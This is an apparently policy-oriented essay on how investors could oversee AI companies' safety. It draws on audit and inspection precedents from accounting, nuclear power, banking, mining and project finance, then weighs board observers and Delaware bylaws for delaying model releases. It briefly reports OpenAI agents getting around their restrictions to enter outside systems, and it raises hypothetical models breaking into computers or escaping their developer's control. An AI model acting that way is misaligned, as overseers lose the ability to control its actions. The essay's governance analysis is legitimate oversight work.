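Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the model for Angela Huyue Zhang's proposal in The Korea Times, covers a company's internal controls, such as a rule that the employee who orders goods cannot also approve the payment. At larger companies, the auditor gives a separate opinion on these controls every year. If the auditor finds a material weakness, a flaw that could easily let an important error into the accounts, the auditor must state that the controls are ineffective, even if that year's accounts are correct. Shareholders can therefore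 learn about a weakness before it costs them money.

A newly listed company does not need an auditor's opinion on its controls until its second annual report, so Anthropic's shareholders will probably not see one until early 2028. That opinion will cover only financial reporting.

Accounting also shows how an audit can fail. Brundage and colleagues note that Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $27 million for consulting and $25 million for auditing, so the firm was checking arrangements it had helped to design. Auditors also have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud. They promise only "reasonable assurance" that the accounts are right, but many people believe a clean audit rules out fraud.

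### Nuclear power

The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission typically stations two resident inspectors at each American nuclear plant, according to Nilsen (2026) in *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown*. The operator must give them immediate access, equal to what its own employees have. Staff may not tell colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to, under the rule in FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 10. Energy § 10.50.70 Inspections*.

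Visiting specialists check areas like radiation protection and cybersecurity. The NRC spent about 4,500 hours inspecting the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland in 2018, according to The Calvert Recorder's *Fewer nuke plant inspections considered*. Two people working full time would need more than a year to do that much.

The NRC publishes its inspection reports, although it withholds most details of plant security. Shareholders can therefore read the findings at the same time as neighbours and competitors. An NRC employee told Nilsen that the inspectors find problems that operators miss. However, the public reports depend on the government's willingness to inspect. In March 2026 Nilsen reported that the NRC was proposing to cut its annual inspection hours by 40%, though officials said this would not affect the resident inspectors.

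METR's employee-level access to Anthropic resembles that of an NRC resident inspector at a nuclear plant. The main difference is that METR has access by agreement, while the law requires nuclear operators to admit the NRC.

Nuclear operators also inspect one another. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company licensed to run an American commercial plant belongs to it. INPO describes its methods in a chapter of the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). Its teams, which include staff from other operators, visit each plant about every two years. They watch crews handle simulated emergencies and compare the plant with standards that often exceed the legal minimum.

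The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) gives each nuclear plant it evaluates an overall score from 1 to 5, and the operator's chief executive hears the results. INPO's members must not share the reports outside their organisations, so public shareholders do not see them. INPO argues that employees speak frankly only because they trust it to keep what they say private.

INPO sends copies of its evaluation reports to the operators' collective insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, and the results affect what members pay for insurance. The owners of a badly run plant therefore bear some of the cost without ever seeing the report. INPO must also make sure the NRC learns of any breach of federal rules that the operator has not reported. But in 1991 the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that the NRC did not routinely use the evaluation reports.

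INPO credits this system with large improvements in safety and reliability. But the NRC was inspecting the same plants throughout, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the peer reviews.

AI companies might find peer review harder to accept than nuclear operators do. INPO's members support it because they know that one operator's accident would hurt them all, and most of them do not compete for the same customers. Anthropic and OpenAI are direct competitors, so each would hesitate to let the other's engineers examine an unreleased model. They would more readily admit an insurer because it has no model of its own to sell.

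### Banking

Bank examiners can see nearly everything in a bank, but the bank's shareholders learn very little from them. Federal law lets examiners open any loan file and question any employee, and some examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. Examiners give each bank a rating called CAMELS, which stands for capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. The scale runs from 1, the best, to 5 (Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, 2005).

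A listed bank cannot tell its shareholders its supervisory rating. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, treats examination reports as its own property. An OCC bulletin (2019) told banks not to disclose any part of them without the agency's written permission, with very limited exceptions.

A bank may show the findings to its directors, officers and employees and, within limits, to its accountants and lawyers. It must check with its regulator before showing them to shareholders, according to Community Banking Connections' *Confidential Supervisory Information Disclosure Rules*. Some insurers began asking for the ratings before selling liability cover for a bank's directors. The FDIC reminded banks that they could not give insurers the ratings, though nuclear operators do share theirs with insurers.

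One reason for the secrecy is that a poor rating could prompt depositors to withdraw their money at once, which might bring down a bank that could have fixed its problems. But secrecy also leaves investors unaware of trouble. Silicon Valley Bank's shareholders had not been able to read its supervisory findings. A Federal Reserve review later found that the bank had 31 unresolved findings when it failed in March 2023, about three times as many as similar banks.

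Shareholders can read the formal enforcement actions that the agencies publish and the bank's own reports on its loans and deposits, but they cannot see the examiner's assessment. An essay in Open Banker, a newsletter on financial policy, calls the secrecy "both bad law and bad policy" and says that supervisors almost never have to justify their decisions in public.

The danger of a run is a weak reason to hide an AI company's safety rating. Customers might leave after a bad result, but they have no deposits to withdraw, so they could not make the company collapse within days. The risk of helping attackers is a better reason to withhold details of a security weakness, but the auditor could still publish a general conclusion.

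If Congress created an AI regulator modeled on bank regulators, shareholders could know less than they do now. The Federal Reserve's regulations (eCFR) define confidential supervisory information to include "any information derived from or related to" what its examiners collect. Under a similar rule, an AI developer might break the law by publishing an embarrassing official finding.

### Mining

On 25 January 2019 a tailings dam, which holds mining waste, collapsed at an iron ore mine near Brumadinho in Brazil and killed 272 people. The mine belonged to Vale, a listed company. Investors wanted to know which other dams could fail, but there was no global public register of tailings dams. In many cases investors could not tell which company was responsible for a dam, according to the Church of England's *The request to the mining industry*.

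In April 2019 the Church of England Pensions Board and the ethics council of Sweden's public pension funds wrote to 683 listed companies in mining and related industries, asking for details of every tailings dam. Church Times' *Information about tailings dams made public after pressure* (2019) reports that 96 other investors supported them. The investors had no legal right to the information, so they put pressure on the companies by publishing a list of those that had and had not replied, according to Pensions Age's *‘First steps’ taken to drive highest standards of tailings management*.

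They could also threaten to sell their shares. By then the group had grown to 100 investors with $12.5 trillion in assets, and they could review their stakes in companies that stayed silent, according to Mining Weekly's *Non-disclosure of dam safety risks could prompt big investors to pull out*. More than 200 companies had released data by the time of that report. By June, over half of the 50 largest miners had disclosed which of their dams would pose "extreme" or "very high" risks if they collapsed. By October the investors had approached 726 companies, and that month they announced a public database of the answers, according to the Church of England.

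The data showed where the dams were, but investors also wanted someone to check that companies were looking after them. Sustainable Investor's *Investor Initiative Targets Laggard Mining Firms* describes how investors helped write the Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management with an association of large mining companies and the UN Environment Programme. The standard, published in August 2020, requires companies to have independent specialists review their dams and to publish a summary of the main findings. Shareholders do not choose the reviewers or receive the full reports.

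Many companies have been slow to sign up. *Church of England rattles tailings sabre* (Jacobsen, 2022) reports that 79 had done so by January 2022, and that the Pensions Board said it would vote against re-electing the heads of 183 others. Two years later, the Church of England (2024) counted 77 listed companies that had signed up and said that investors with $25 trillion would target more than 100 smaller miners that had not.

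The number of companies that had signed hardly changed between 2022 and 2024. They made up a third of the industry by market value in 2022 and over half in 2024, but these figures aren't comparable because the first covers only companies with tailings dams and the second covers all listed miners.

Commitments also take years to carry out. The large miners in the industry association had until August 2025 to bring all their dams up to the standard. The standard's sponsors launched an institute to oversee independent audits only in January 2025. By 2026 the investors had obtained a public database, an audited standard and commitments from about half the industry by value, but it was too early to tell whether the audits had made dams safer.

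The Church of England's *Investor Action to Target Companies Not Implementing Global Industry Standard on Tailings* counted 12 more collapses of tailings or waste facilities since Brumadinho, three of them fatal. One in Myanmar killed 126 people. Several of the 12 happened at unlisted companies, where pension funds had no shares to vote or sell.

This is the most encouraging precedent for AI investors, because the funds got safety information that no law entitled them to. It helped that they asked for the information to be public, so no company had to worry about favouring some shareholders over others. They also asked the whole industry at once, which made it harder for one company to complain that disclosure would help its rivals. AI investors could similarly ask every developer which outsiders tested its latest model, how much time they had, and whether they also examined the models its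 staff use internally.

However, AI investors would have less power if a company refused. Most large miners have no founder with a majority of the votes, so investors can put some pressure on them by threatening to vote against the chairman. Mark Zuckerberg or Anthropic's founders could ignore that threat. The mining campaign also followed a disaster that killed 272 people, and investors might find it much harder to organise so many funds before an AI disaster.

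### Project finance

In project finance, banks lend to a separate company that owns a single plant, such as a power station. They usually have little or no claim on its parent company, so they may lose their money if the plant does not work. Before they lend, they appoint an engineering firm, known as the independent engineer, to check the design, budget and timetable. The firm works for the lenders, although the borrower normally pays its fees.

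The loan contract lets the engineer visit the site and read the construction contracts and test results. The lenders pay out the loan in stages. Each time the borrower asks for money, the engineer inspects the work and certifies, for example, that the foundations are finished and that the remaining funds will cover the rest of the job. Without the certificate, the lenders can refuse to pay. At the end, the engineer confirms that the plant has passed its performance tests, which might include several days at full output.

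Lenders to an energy project get the engineer's reports in confidence. The energy company's shareholders normally do not see them, although buyers of the project's bonds may find a version in the offering document.

An investor in a private AI company could copy part of this. For example, a fund that agreed to put $3 billion into OpenAI in three equal payments could make each payment after the first depend on an auditor's certificate that OpenAI had carried out the tests in its own safety policy. Someone who buys listed shares has no later payment to withhold, because they pay the full price at once, usually to another investor.

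The certificate protects the people who pay for the plant, but it may not protect the neighbours. An engineer can certify a plant that meets every legal pollution limit but still makes people nearby ill. A fund that hired an AI auditor to protect its $3 billion might likewise take little interest in harm that would never reduce the value of its shares.

### What AI companies could copy

| Industry | Who inspects, and on what authority | What they can see | Who gets the full findings | What shareholders learn |
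| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company accounts | An accounting firm, under federal law | Any record relevant to the accounts | The board's audit committee gets the most detail | The published opinions on the accounts and, at larger companies, on internal controls |
| Nuclear power: the regulator | NRC inspectors, under federal law | The whole plant, with the same access as staff | The operator and the NRC | Nearly everything except security details, because the reports are public |
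| Nuclear power: peer review | INPO teams, under the terms of membership | Operations, training, management and safety culture | The operator and its insurer | Nothing directly |
| Banking | Government examiners, under banking law | Nearly everything | The bank and its regulators | Formal enforcement actions, but not the rating or the report |
| Mining | Independent specialists, under a voluntary standard | The dams, their records and how the company manages them | The mining company | Published data and a summary of the main findings |
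| Project finance | An engineering firm, under the loan contract | The site, contracts and test results | The lenders | Usually nothing |

None of these industries normally gives public shareholders the inspector's full report before everyone else or lets them order an inspection. An investor who asked Anthropic for an auditor's complete file would therefore be making a very unusual request. Asking for an independent auditor's published conclusion would be much more ordinary, since accountants, nuclear inspectors and many mining companies already provide something similar.

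AI companies could adopt several of these practices now, because they do not require an agreed definition of a safe model. A committee of independent directors could hire the safety auditor and bar it from selling the company consulting services. Like a nuclear inspector, the auditor could have the same access as staff and arrive unannounced to compare the company's system cards with its records.

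Certificates and ratings are harder to copy in AI, because AI safety has few agreed rules. An engineer can certify a power station because the contract states how much electricity it must produce, but there is no comparable agreement on how much help with a cyberattack makes a model too dangerous to release. If two auditors rated the same model 2 and 4, investors could not tell whether one had done poor work or chosen a stricter limit.

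The mining standard appeared about a year and a half after Brumadinho, which shows that an industry can write one quickly. But engineers had already been studying dam failures for decades, while the most capable AI models are only months old and change constantly. Until AI has better standards, investors would learn more from a description of what the auditor tested and found than from a single grade.

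## What a board observer can see and do

Shareholders who read the summary of a safety audit usually learn about a problem after the company has dealt with it or failed to. A board observer can hear about it while the directors are still deciding what to do, but has no vote and normally has to keep what they hear confidential.

### How an investor gets an observer

Private investors who cannot get a director on the board often ask for an observer as a condition of investing, according to the law firm Troutman (2019). Lenders sometimes ask for one too (Kramer Levin, *Avoiding Board Observer Liability Under Section 11 of the Securities Act*). Some investors prefer an observer to a director because a director has to put the company's interests before the investor's.

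The right to a board observer seat usually comes from an investors' rights agreement, which a company signs with the investors in a financing round, or from a side letter, which is a separate contract with one investor. A board can also admit an observer by passing a resolution. A resolution is easier to arrange but less secure, because the board can repeal it at its next meeting, whereas an investor with a contract can sue to enforce it.

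Many American start-ups work from a model agreement written by the National Venture Capital Association, the trade body for venture funds. Under it, the company promises to invite the observer to every board meeting and to send them the notices, minutes and papers directors get. The observer promises to keep these confidential. The company can hold back papers or ask the observer to leave to protect trade secrets or its lawyers' advice, or if the observer has a conflict of interest.

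A company could use the trade secrets exception to hide almost everything a safety observer would want to see, including the test results for an unreleased model. An investor who cared about safety would need to narrow the exception, perhaps to the model's weights and training methods. The investor would also need the right to attend committee meetings, because someone who attended only the full meetings of Anthropic's board might hear a ten-minute summary of what its safety and risk committee had spent a day discussing.

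Neither a board observer nor a shareholder who inspects the company's records learns much about an evaluation that only executives have seen. The observer can at least ask about it if the chair lets observers speak.

Under the model agreement, the observer's right ends just before the company goes public, as do most private investors' rights to information. A fund that wants to sell its shares freely would rather not have confidential board information. But no general rule bans observers at listed companies, and Tibet Pharmaceuticals, a Nasdaq-listed seller of traditional medicines, had two.

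### Why an observer is not a director

The registration statement for Tibet's public offering took effect in late 2010. The company let the investment bank that handled the offering choose two non-voting board observers. They would stay until buyers in the offering owned less than 5% of the company, or the share price had roughly quadrupled and stayed there for 15 trading days. The company paid them as much as it paid its independent directors.

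Tibet did not tell investors that its operating business had defaulted on a government loan, or that the Chinese government had then frozen the business's assets. A bank auctioned the assets, Nasdaq halted trading, and the share price collapsed. Investors sued the observers, among others, under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. Under that section, directors and people "performing similar functions" can be liable for false or missing information in a registration statement even if they did not mean to deceive anyone.

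The case reached the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court whose territory includes Delaware, and two of the three judges ruled for the observers. Hardiman (2019), writing for the majority in *Obasi Investment Ltd v. Tibet Pharmaceuticals, Inc*, explained that the observers could not vote, that their loyalty was to the bank rather than to Tibet's shareholders, and that the shareholders could not vote them out. Tibet had told investors that the observers might "significantly influence" the board, but Hardiman did not think that gave them any power. He compared them to an outside investment analyst whose opinion the directors respect.

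Judge Cowen dissented, arguing that influence is a form of power and that an observer can have more of it than a director, who may vote on a matter and lose.

The ruling covers one part of one statute, and the judges considered only how the registration statement described the observers, not what they did. Proskauer's *Third Circuit Discusses Important Differences Between Board Observers and Directors* (2019) says the court suggested its analysis might apply to observers in other situations. Kramer Levin calls the law on observers' liability undeveloped. Lawyers generally assume an observer owes the company no fiduciary duty, unless the observer has agreed to one or is really running the company.

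An observer for shareholders would be free to argue for caution, even when it would cost the company money, or to press for an early release. Shareholders could not sue the observer for disloyalty in either case, or for staying silent about a danger the observer had noticed.

### When the lawyers come in

Under attorney-client privilege, a court will not normally make a company hand over its lawyers' confidential advice. The company can lose this protection if it lets an outsider hear the advice, and a board observer, unlike a director, may count as an outsider. After an accident, the victims' lawyers could argue that the company gave up its privilege by letting an observer listen. The company might answer that it and the observer's fund had a common legal interest, but a shared financial interest is often not enough.

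Most companies avoid the risk by sending the observer out. This is a serious problem for a safety observer, because a board will probably want a lawyer present when it discusses a bad incident.

Privilege protects legal advice but not the underlying facts. If a model breaks into another company's computers, the lawyer's opinion on who might sue is privileged, but the record of what the model did does not become privileged just because the lawyer has a copy. An observer agreement could require the company to put the facts and the legal advice in separate documents and give the observer the one containing the facts.

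### Observers from competitors

Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a 1914 antitrust law, bars anyone from being a director or officer of two competing companies at the same time. The ban applies without proof of harm, but only to companies above certain sizes. BCLP's *Disconnecting Companies* puts one threshold at about $51 million in capital and undivided profits, which the largest AI developers easily exceed.

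The statute doesn't mention observers, but the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission think it can cover them. Their *Statement of Interest of the United States and Federal Trade Commission* (2025), filed in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, argues that an observer may count as a director "in certain circumstances", such as when a company uses one to get into a rival's meeting that a director could not lawfully attend. It adds that the observer's resignation may not end the matter, because the company that sent the observer can still use the confidential information it learned.

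Lawyers disagreed about how new the filing's position was. Cadwalader, in *Board Observers Are Subject to the Antitrust Laws' Prohibition on Interlocking Directorates*, interpreted it to mean that observers face the same ban as directors, while BCLP described it as a request for the court to expand the law. The filing came in the last days of the Biden administration, but it had Republican support. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected only to a separate argument about unfair competition. In November 2025, Bloomberg Government's *Clayton Act Scrutiny's Rise Calls for Board Interlock Review* reported that scrutiny of shared directors was still increasing.

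No judge settled the question in Musk's case. Microsoft's observer had left OpenAI four months before Musk added the claim, so he had no current injury, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). The judge dismissed that claim, and Musk later lost the case at trial, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk loses case against Sam Altman over OpenAI mission*. Companies may still prefer not to contest the officials' view. The Chinese technology company Tencent gave up its right to appoint directors or observers at the game developer Epic Games in 2024, after the Department of Justice looked into it.

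A pension fund does not build AI models, so it could probably appoint an observer at one developer without breaking the Clayton Act. Appointing the same person at both Anthropic and OpenAI would be riskier. A universal owner might like this because the observer could compare the two companies' precautions, but the observer would also hear both companies' product plans, which is what antitrust officials want to prevent.

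Sam Altman told the court that some investors in OpenAI's October 2024 funding round had a continuing right to confidential information, but would lose it if they made "non-passive investments" in competitors. An index fund's small holding in Alphabet would presumably count as passive, but a venture fund with this right would lose it by investing in Anthropic and helping to run the company.

### Microsoft and Apple at OpenAI

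By November 2023 Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI but had neither a director nor an observer on its board. It learned that the board was dismissing Altman only minutes before the public did. After he returned, OpenAI gave Microsoft a non-voting observer seat. Dee Templeton, a Microsoft vice president who worked on partnerships, held it until July 2024, according to Gizmodo's *Musk's Lawsuit Against OpenAI Gets a Boost From Lina Khan's FTC*.

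Microsoft told OpenAI it was giving up its observer seat because the new board had made good progress. Musk's lawyers claimed the real reason was pressure from antitrust regulators, but the judge found they had presented no concrete evidence of this.

Press reports in July 2024 said that Apple would also get a board observer at OpenAI, as part of the agreement to add ChatGPT to iPhones, and that the observer would be Phil Schiller, who ran Apple's App Store. After Microsoft gave up its seat, Apple did not take up its own, and OpenAI said it would hold regular meetings with its main partners and investors instead. These meetings are a weak substitute because management decides what to tell those attending, whereas an observer sees what the directors see, apart from the exclusions.

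### Amazon and Google at Anthropic

Amazon and Google have each invested billions of dollars in Anthropic without getting a board observer seat like the one Microsoft had at OpenAI. Amazon said in 2024 that it would have no seat on the board. Court documents made public in March 2025 showed that Google had no voting rights, board seat or board observer.

Anthropic did accept other terms from Amazon and Google. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amazon's stake is capped at 12% and that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, which Anthropic blacked out in the published contracts. Google could therefore affect a release without anyone in the boardroom, because if Anthropic held back a profitable model and missed a target, it might lose some of Google's funding as well as the model's revenue.

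### The foundation's observers at OpenAI

OpenAI has used observers differently since it restructured in October 2025. At first, all the foundation's directors also sat on the commercial company's board except Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the foundation's Safety and Security Committee. Kolter is an observer on the commercial board. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, he can attend all the board's meetings and see the information it receives about safety.

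OpenAI promised in *Our structure* that within a year a second foundation director would leave the commercial board and become an observer. Paul Christiano became the second observer in September 2026, a month before the deadline, but he was a new director, not one who had left the commercial board. He also joined the safety committee, according to the OpenAI Foundation. He kept his job as an adviser at the government centre that tests AI models but will take no part in its model evaluations or any of its work involving OpenAI.

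Kolter and Christiano have more power to act on what they hear than a venture fund's observer would. Stokel-Walker reports that their committee can stop a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Kolter and Christiano also have no duty to help run the business they are watching, because they have no seat on the commercial board.

Most of their fellow foundation directors do have that duty. The bankers David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards at once. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law at UCLA, told Stokel-Walker that for people on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

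### An observer for public shareholders

Public shareholders have no right to an observer at any of the listed AI companies, so a board would have to agree to one. If every shareholder could then vote on the observer, four of Anthropic's founders could choose the person meant to monitor them. The company could avoid this by excluding founders' and executives' shares from the vote and letting large funds nominate the candidates.

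The observer should know enough to question a model evaluation and should have no ties to a competitor. A fixed term would stop the company from dismissing an observer who asked awkward questions. The company would probably have to pay the observer, as Tibet did, because few qualified people would do so much work unpaid.

Deciding whom the observer could tell is harder. If the observer reported only to the funds that had nominated candidates, those funds would know more than other shareholders and might have to stop trading. If the observer could tell nobody, shareholders would gain little. It would be better for the observer to publish a short statement every year, available to all shareholders at the same time. In it, the observer could say whether the directors had read an independent safety review before each major release, and whether the company had rejected any of the reviewers' recommendations.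 The company could remove details that would help attackers but could not change the answers.

The table compares such an observer with the two existing kinds.

| | A venture fund's observer | The foundation's observers at OpenAI | A possible observer for public shareholders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses them | The fund | The foundation | Shareholders other than founders and executives |
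| Whom they can tell | Usually the fund, in confidence | The foundation's safety committee | The directors, and the public once a year |
| What can follow if the board ignores a warning | The fund can refuse to invest more | The committee can stop the release | The observer can object, publish or resign |

Suppose Anthropic's board reads on a Monday that outside testers want four more weeks with a new model that the executives plan to release on Friday. The observer could ask the directors why they think it is safe to go ahead, and ask for the objection to be recorded in the minutes. A shareholder might get those minutes through a books-and-records demand and use them to show that the directors knew of the danger, but only months after the release.

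The observer might also go to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, if the agreement allowed it. The trustees can replace directors, but they probably could not do so by Friday. If Anthropic had lied to investors about the tests, the observer could tell the SEC. SEC rules forbid companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible securities violations. But releasing a model too early is not in itself a securities violation.

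As a last resort, the observer could resign and announce it. That would embarrass the company, but the observer might not be free to explain why, and shareholders would lose the only person watching the board for them. The agreement could help the observer more by requiring the board to answer any safety objection in writing before the release. Directors would then have to give a reason for going ahead under their own names, which some might find difficult.

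### Whether observers make a difference

The best argument for observers is that their presence changes how people behave. Executives who know that an AI safety expert will read their paper have more reason to include bad results. A director with doubts about a release may find it easier to speak up after an observer has asked the first question. Companies and regulators also treat observers as influential. Tibet warned investors about its observers' influence, and in 2023 three members of the Federal Trade Commission worried that an observer at a rival energy company could influence its decisions.

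Sceptics can point to Microsoft, which had no observer in November 2023 when it offered jobs to Altman and his staff. Altman was back in charge of OpenAI within days. Microsoft gave up its observer seat eight months later and was still OpenAI's most important partner. Its influence came from supplying money and computers, and public shareholders have neither to withhold. The Tibet case is also discouraging, since the company had two observers and still hid a default from its investors.

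Kolter was already an observer in 2026 when OpenAI's AI agents got around their restrictions and entered outside computer systems. By early September he had not commented publicly on the incidents, and OpenAI had not answered TechCrunch's request for his views, according to Cadena 3's *OpenAI incorpora a un destacado investigador crítico de la IA*. He may have pushed hard for changes in private, but outsiders have no way to check. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and that the world should judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". This suggests that he does not think his presence on the board should reassure anyone.

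The sceptics are probably right that an observer on the usual terms would make little difference, because the observer could not vote, withhold money or tell shareholders anything. The right to publish would matter more than the seat itself, because executives deciding whether to ignore a warning would know that shareholders would hear about it.

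## Whether shareholders can delay a model release

No American law or stock exchange rule lets shareholders delay a product release. Like board observers, they can ask the directors to wait but cannot force them to. To get a delay, shareholders would have to work through the people who can order one or obtain a new right from the company.

### Who decides now

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the company's safety policy, decide whether the company has assessed a model's risks well enough and what to do with the model. A board committee on safety and risk helps oversee them. Its two members are Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, according to Reuters.

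Sharma describes an exception in which the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report. It would apply if Anthropic's main argument for releasing a model were that criminals can already get similar help from a rival's model. Either body could then stop the release by refusing approval.

These rules are company policy, and Anthropic can rewrite them. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026 and has revised the policy several times since. The version in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July.

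At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses each model and recommends safeguards before Sam Altman or a designated alternative decides whether to release it. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can overrule a release. Stokel-Walker reports that OpenAI confirmed this power in an October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, during its restructuring. The agreement is harder to drop than an internal policy, but shareholders are not parties to it, so they probably could not sue if the committee let a dangerous model through.

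At the other large developers, executives decide on releases under their boards' supervision. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) concludes that outsiders to most AI laboratories can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything.

### The delays of 2026

Company leaders, not shareholders, ordered the best-known delays of 2026. Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April. On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Its executives appear to have made the decision themselves. The committee would have needed to use its power to stop the release only if they had insisted on going ahead.

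Rosenbacke and colleagues write that an authority to stop is "a claim, not a fact" if nobody has used or tested it, so they would treat the committee's power with caution. Executives at both companies have held back a model when they agreed that it was unsafe. Nobody outside OpenAI has seen what happens when its chief executive wants to release a model and the committee does not.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The company wanted time to better protect its model weights and improve the model's alignment with human values, and was moving more than 100 additional employees to such work.

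This delay affected training rather than a release, but Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models. The company will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones.

Anthropic had been a listed company for 11 days when Amodei made the announcement. It did not need its new shareholders' consent, and its prospectus had warned them that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, according to NDTV Profit. The law also lets management release a model, not just delay one, without asking shareholders.

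### Voting on releases

An advisory resolution is the easiest way for shareholders to express a view on releases, but it is too slow to affect a particular model. Anthropic released Fable 5, its safeguarded Mythos-class model, less than three months after it restricted Mythos itself. A shareholder who objected could not have brought a resolution to a vote in that time, because the filing deadline falls months before the annual meeting. Shareholders could still use a resolution to ask the board to adopt a general policy, such as waiting for outside testers to finish, but the board could decline.

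Shareholders can usually adopt a binding bylaw without the board's agreement. But Delaware's corporation law puts the board in charge of the company's business, and shareholders cannot use a bylaw to take over that job.

The Delaware Supreme Court explained the limit in *CA v. AFSCME* (2008), the case behind the rule on bylaws and company spending described earlier. The pension plan of AFSCME, a public employees' union, owned shares in the software company CA and proposed a bylaw requiring the company to repay the campaign costs of shareholders who got at least one of their candidates onto the board. CA wanted to leave the proposal off its ballot, and the SEC asked the court whether Delaware law allowed such a bylaw.

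The court held that the subject was suitable for a bylaw because it concerned the process of electing directors. Shareholders may regulate how directors make decisions, for example by requiring a meeting or a unanimous vote, but may not dictate particular business decisions.

AFSCME's bylaw still failed because it made no exception for cases in which paying would breach the directors' fiduciary duties, for instance if a shareholder had campaigned out of a personal grudge.

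A bylaw forbidding Anthropic to release any model that can find unknown flaws in banking software would almost certainly fail, because it would decide a business question. A bylaw requiring the full board to vote before each major release would have a better chance.

### Drafting a waiting period

A shareholder who wanted a delay after a bad safety report might propose this:

> If an independent reviewer reports in writing that a model poses a serious risk the company has not adequately controlled, no officer may release the model to customers until 14 days after every director has received the report. The board may shorten or end this period by vote at a meeting, but must record its reasons in the minutes before the release.

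The bylaw leaves the final decision to the directors, which should answer the court's main objection in *CA v. AFSCME*. Suppose criminals are exploiting a flaw in Anthropic's current model, and the new model fixes it. A ban that the directors couldn't lift would leave customers exposed for two weeks, and the directors might breach their duties by obeying it. Under this bylaw, they could meet the same evening and vote to release the new model.

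Section 142 of Delaware's law also helps, because it allows bylaws to set out officers' duties. The bylaw would in effect move some release decisions from two Anthropic executives to the board. The company could reply that banning a release, even for only 14 days, is a business decision. That argument would probably win if the board had no power to end the wait. Since the board would have that power, the bylaw has a reasonable chance of being upheld, though shareholders would have to expect a lawsuit.

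The rule would have a modest effect in the earlier example, in which outside testers ask on a Monday for four more weeks and the executives plan a release on Friday. If the testers reported a serious, uncontrolled risk in writing, the executives could not release the model on Friday on their own authority. They would have to wait until the Monday two weeks after the directors received the report, or persuade the board to vote on an earlier release. The testers would get their four weeks only if the directors chose to grant them.

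The trustees would have more time to talk to the directors or replace them. A director who voted for release would have to give reasons, which a court might read later. Sharma similarly recommends that companies record who overrode a pause, and why, before the release. He also wants finance chiefs to work out the effect of a 90-day delay before a launch, and a bylaw might require the board to see those figures.

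A company could get around the waiting period in several ways:

- It could avoid commissioning a review. At a public benefit corporation, the bylaw could also require regular outside certification, which Delaware law expressly permits.
- It could press the reviewer to call a risk "moderate". A bylaw that applied whenever the reviewer recommended more testing would be harder to avoid.
- It could use the model internally. The bylaw covers only releases to customers, but a model that escaped its developer's control could do harm without ever going on sale.
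- The directors could repeal the bylaw if the charter lets them amend bylaws. Delaware courts have not clearly settled whether shareholders can prevent this.

Shareholders would also have to pass the bylaw. At Anthropic, any four of the seven founders could defeat it, just as they could defeat an advisory resolution. Amazon's outside shareholders have enough votes to adopt such a bylaw, and Delaware law applies. Microsoft's shareholders also have enough votes, but Washington state courts would decide whether the bylaw was valid.

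### Changing the charter

A charter can go further than a bylaw. Under Delaware law, the board manages the company unless the law or the charter provides otherwise, so a charter could give someone else a say over releases. Anthropic's charter, for example, could require the trust's consent before the company releases a model above a certain capability level. The trustees could then block a release without persuading or replacing directors, and executives could not remove the requirement by rewriting a policy.

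Shareholders cannot start this process, however, because the board has to propose the amendment. They could ask for one through an advisory resolution, but at Anthropic the amendment would still need the board's agreement and then the founders' votes.

The trustees might not want the power to delay a release either. The trust now chooses directors, and it would need technical staff or outside advisers to judge a model. If it had to approve every release, it could also delay harmless ones.

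### A veto by contract

A large investor might negotiate a contractual veto over releases. The main Delaware case on such vetoes concerns Moelis & Company, an investment bank. The day before its shares began trading in 2014, the bank signed an agreement with its founder, Ken Moelis. The agreement required the board to get his written consent for 18 kinds of action, which together covered almost everything a board does.

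A pension fund for firefighters in West Palm Beach, Florida, sued in 2023. In February 2024, Delaware's Court of Chancery struck down the consent requirements because they took away too much of the board's authority to manage the bank. The judge said the bank could have achieved much the same thing through its charter.

Many companies had similar agreements, and Delaware's legislature changed the law within months. Since August 2024, section 122(18) has let a company promise a current or future stockholder that it will not take a specified action without somebody's consent. The company must receive something in return, and the contract cannot include a term that would be unlawful in the charter. In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Moelis decision because the pension fund had sued too late, without deciding whether the agreement had been valid under the old law.

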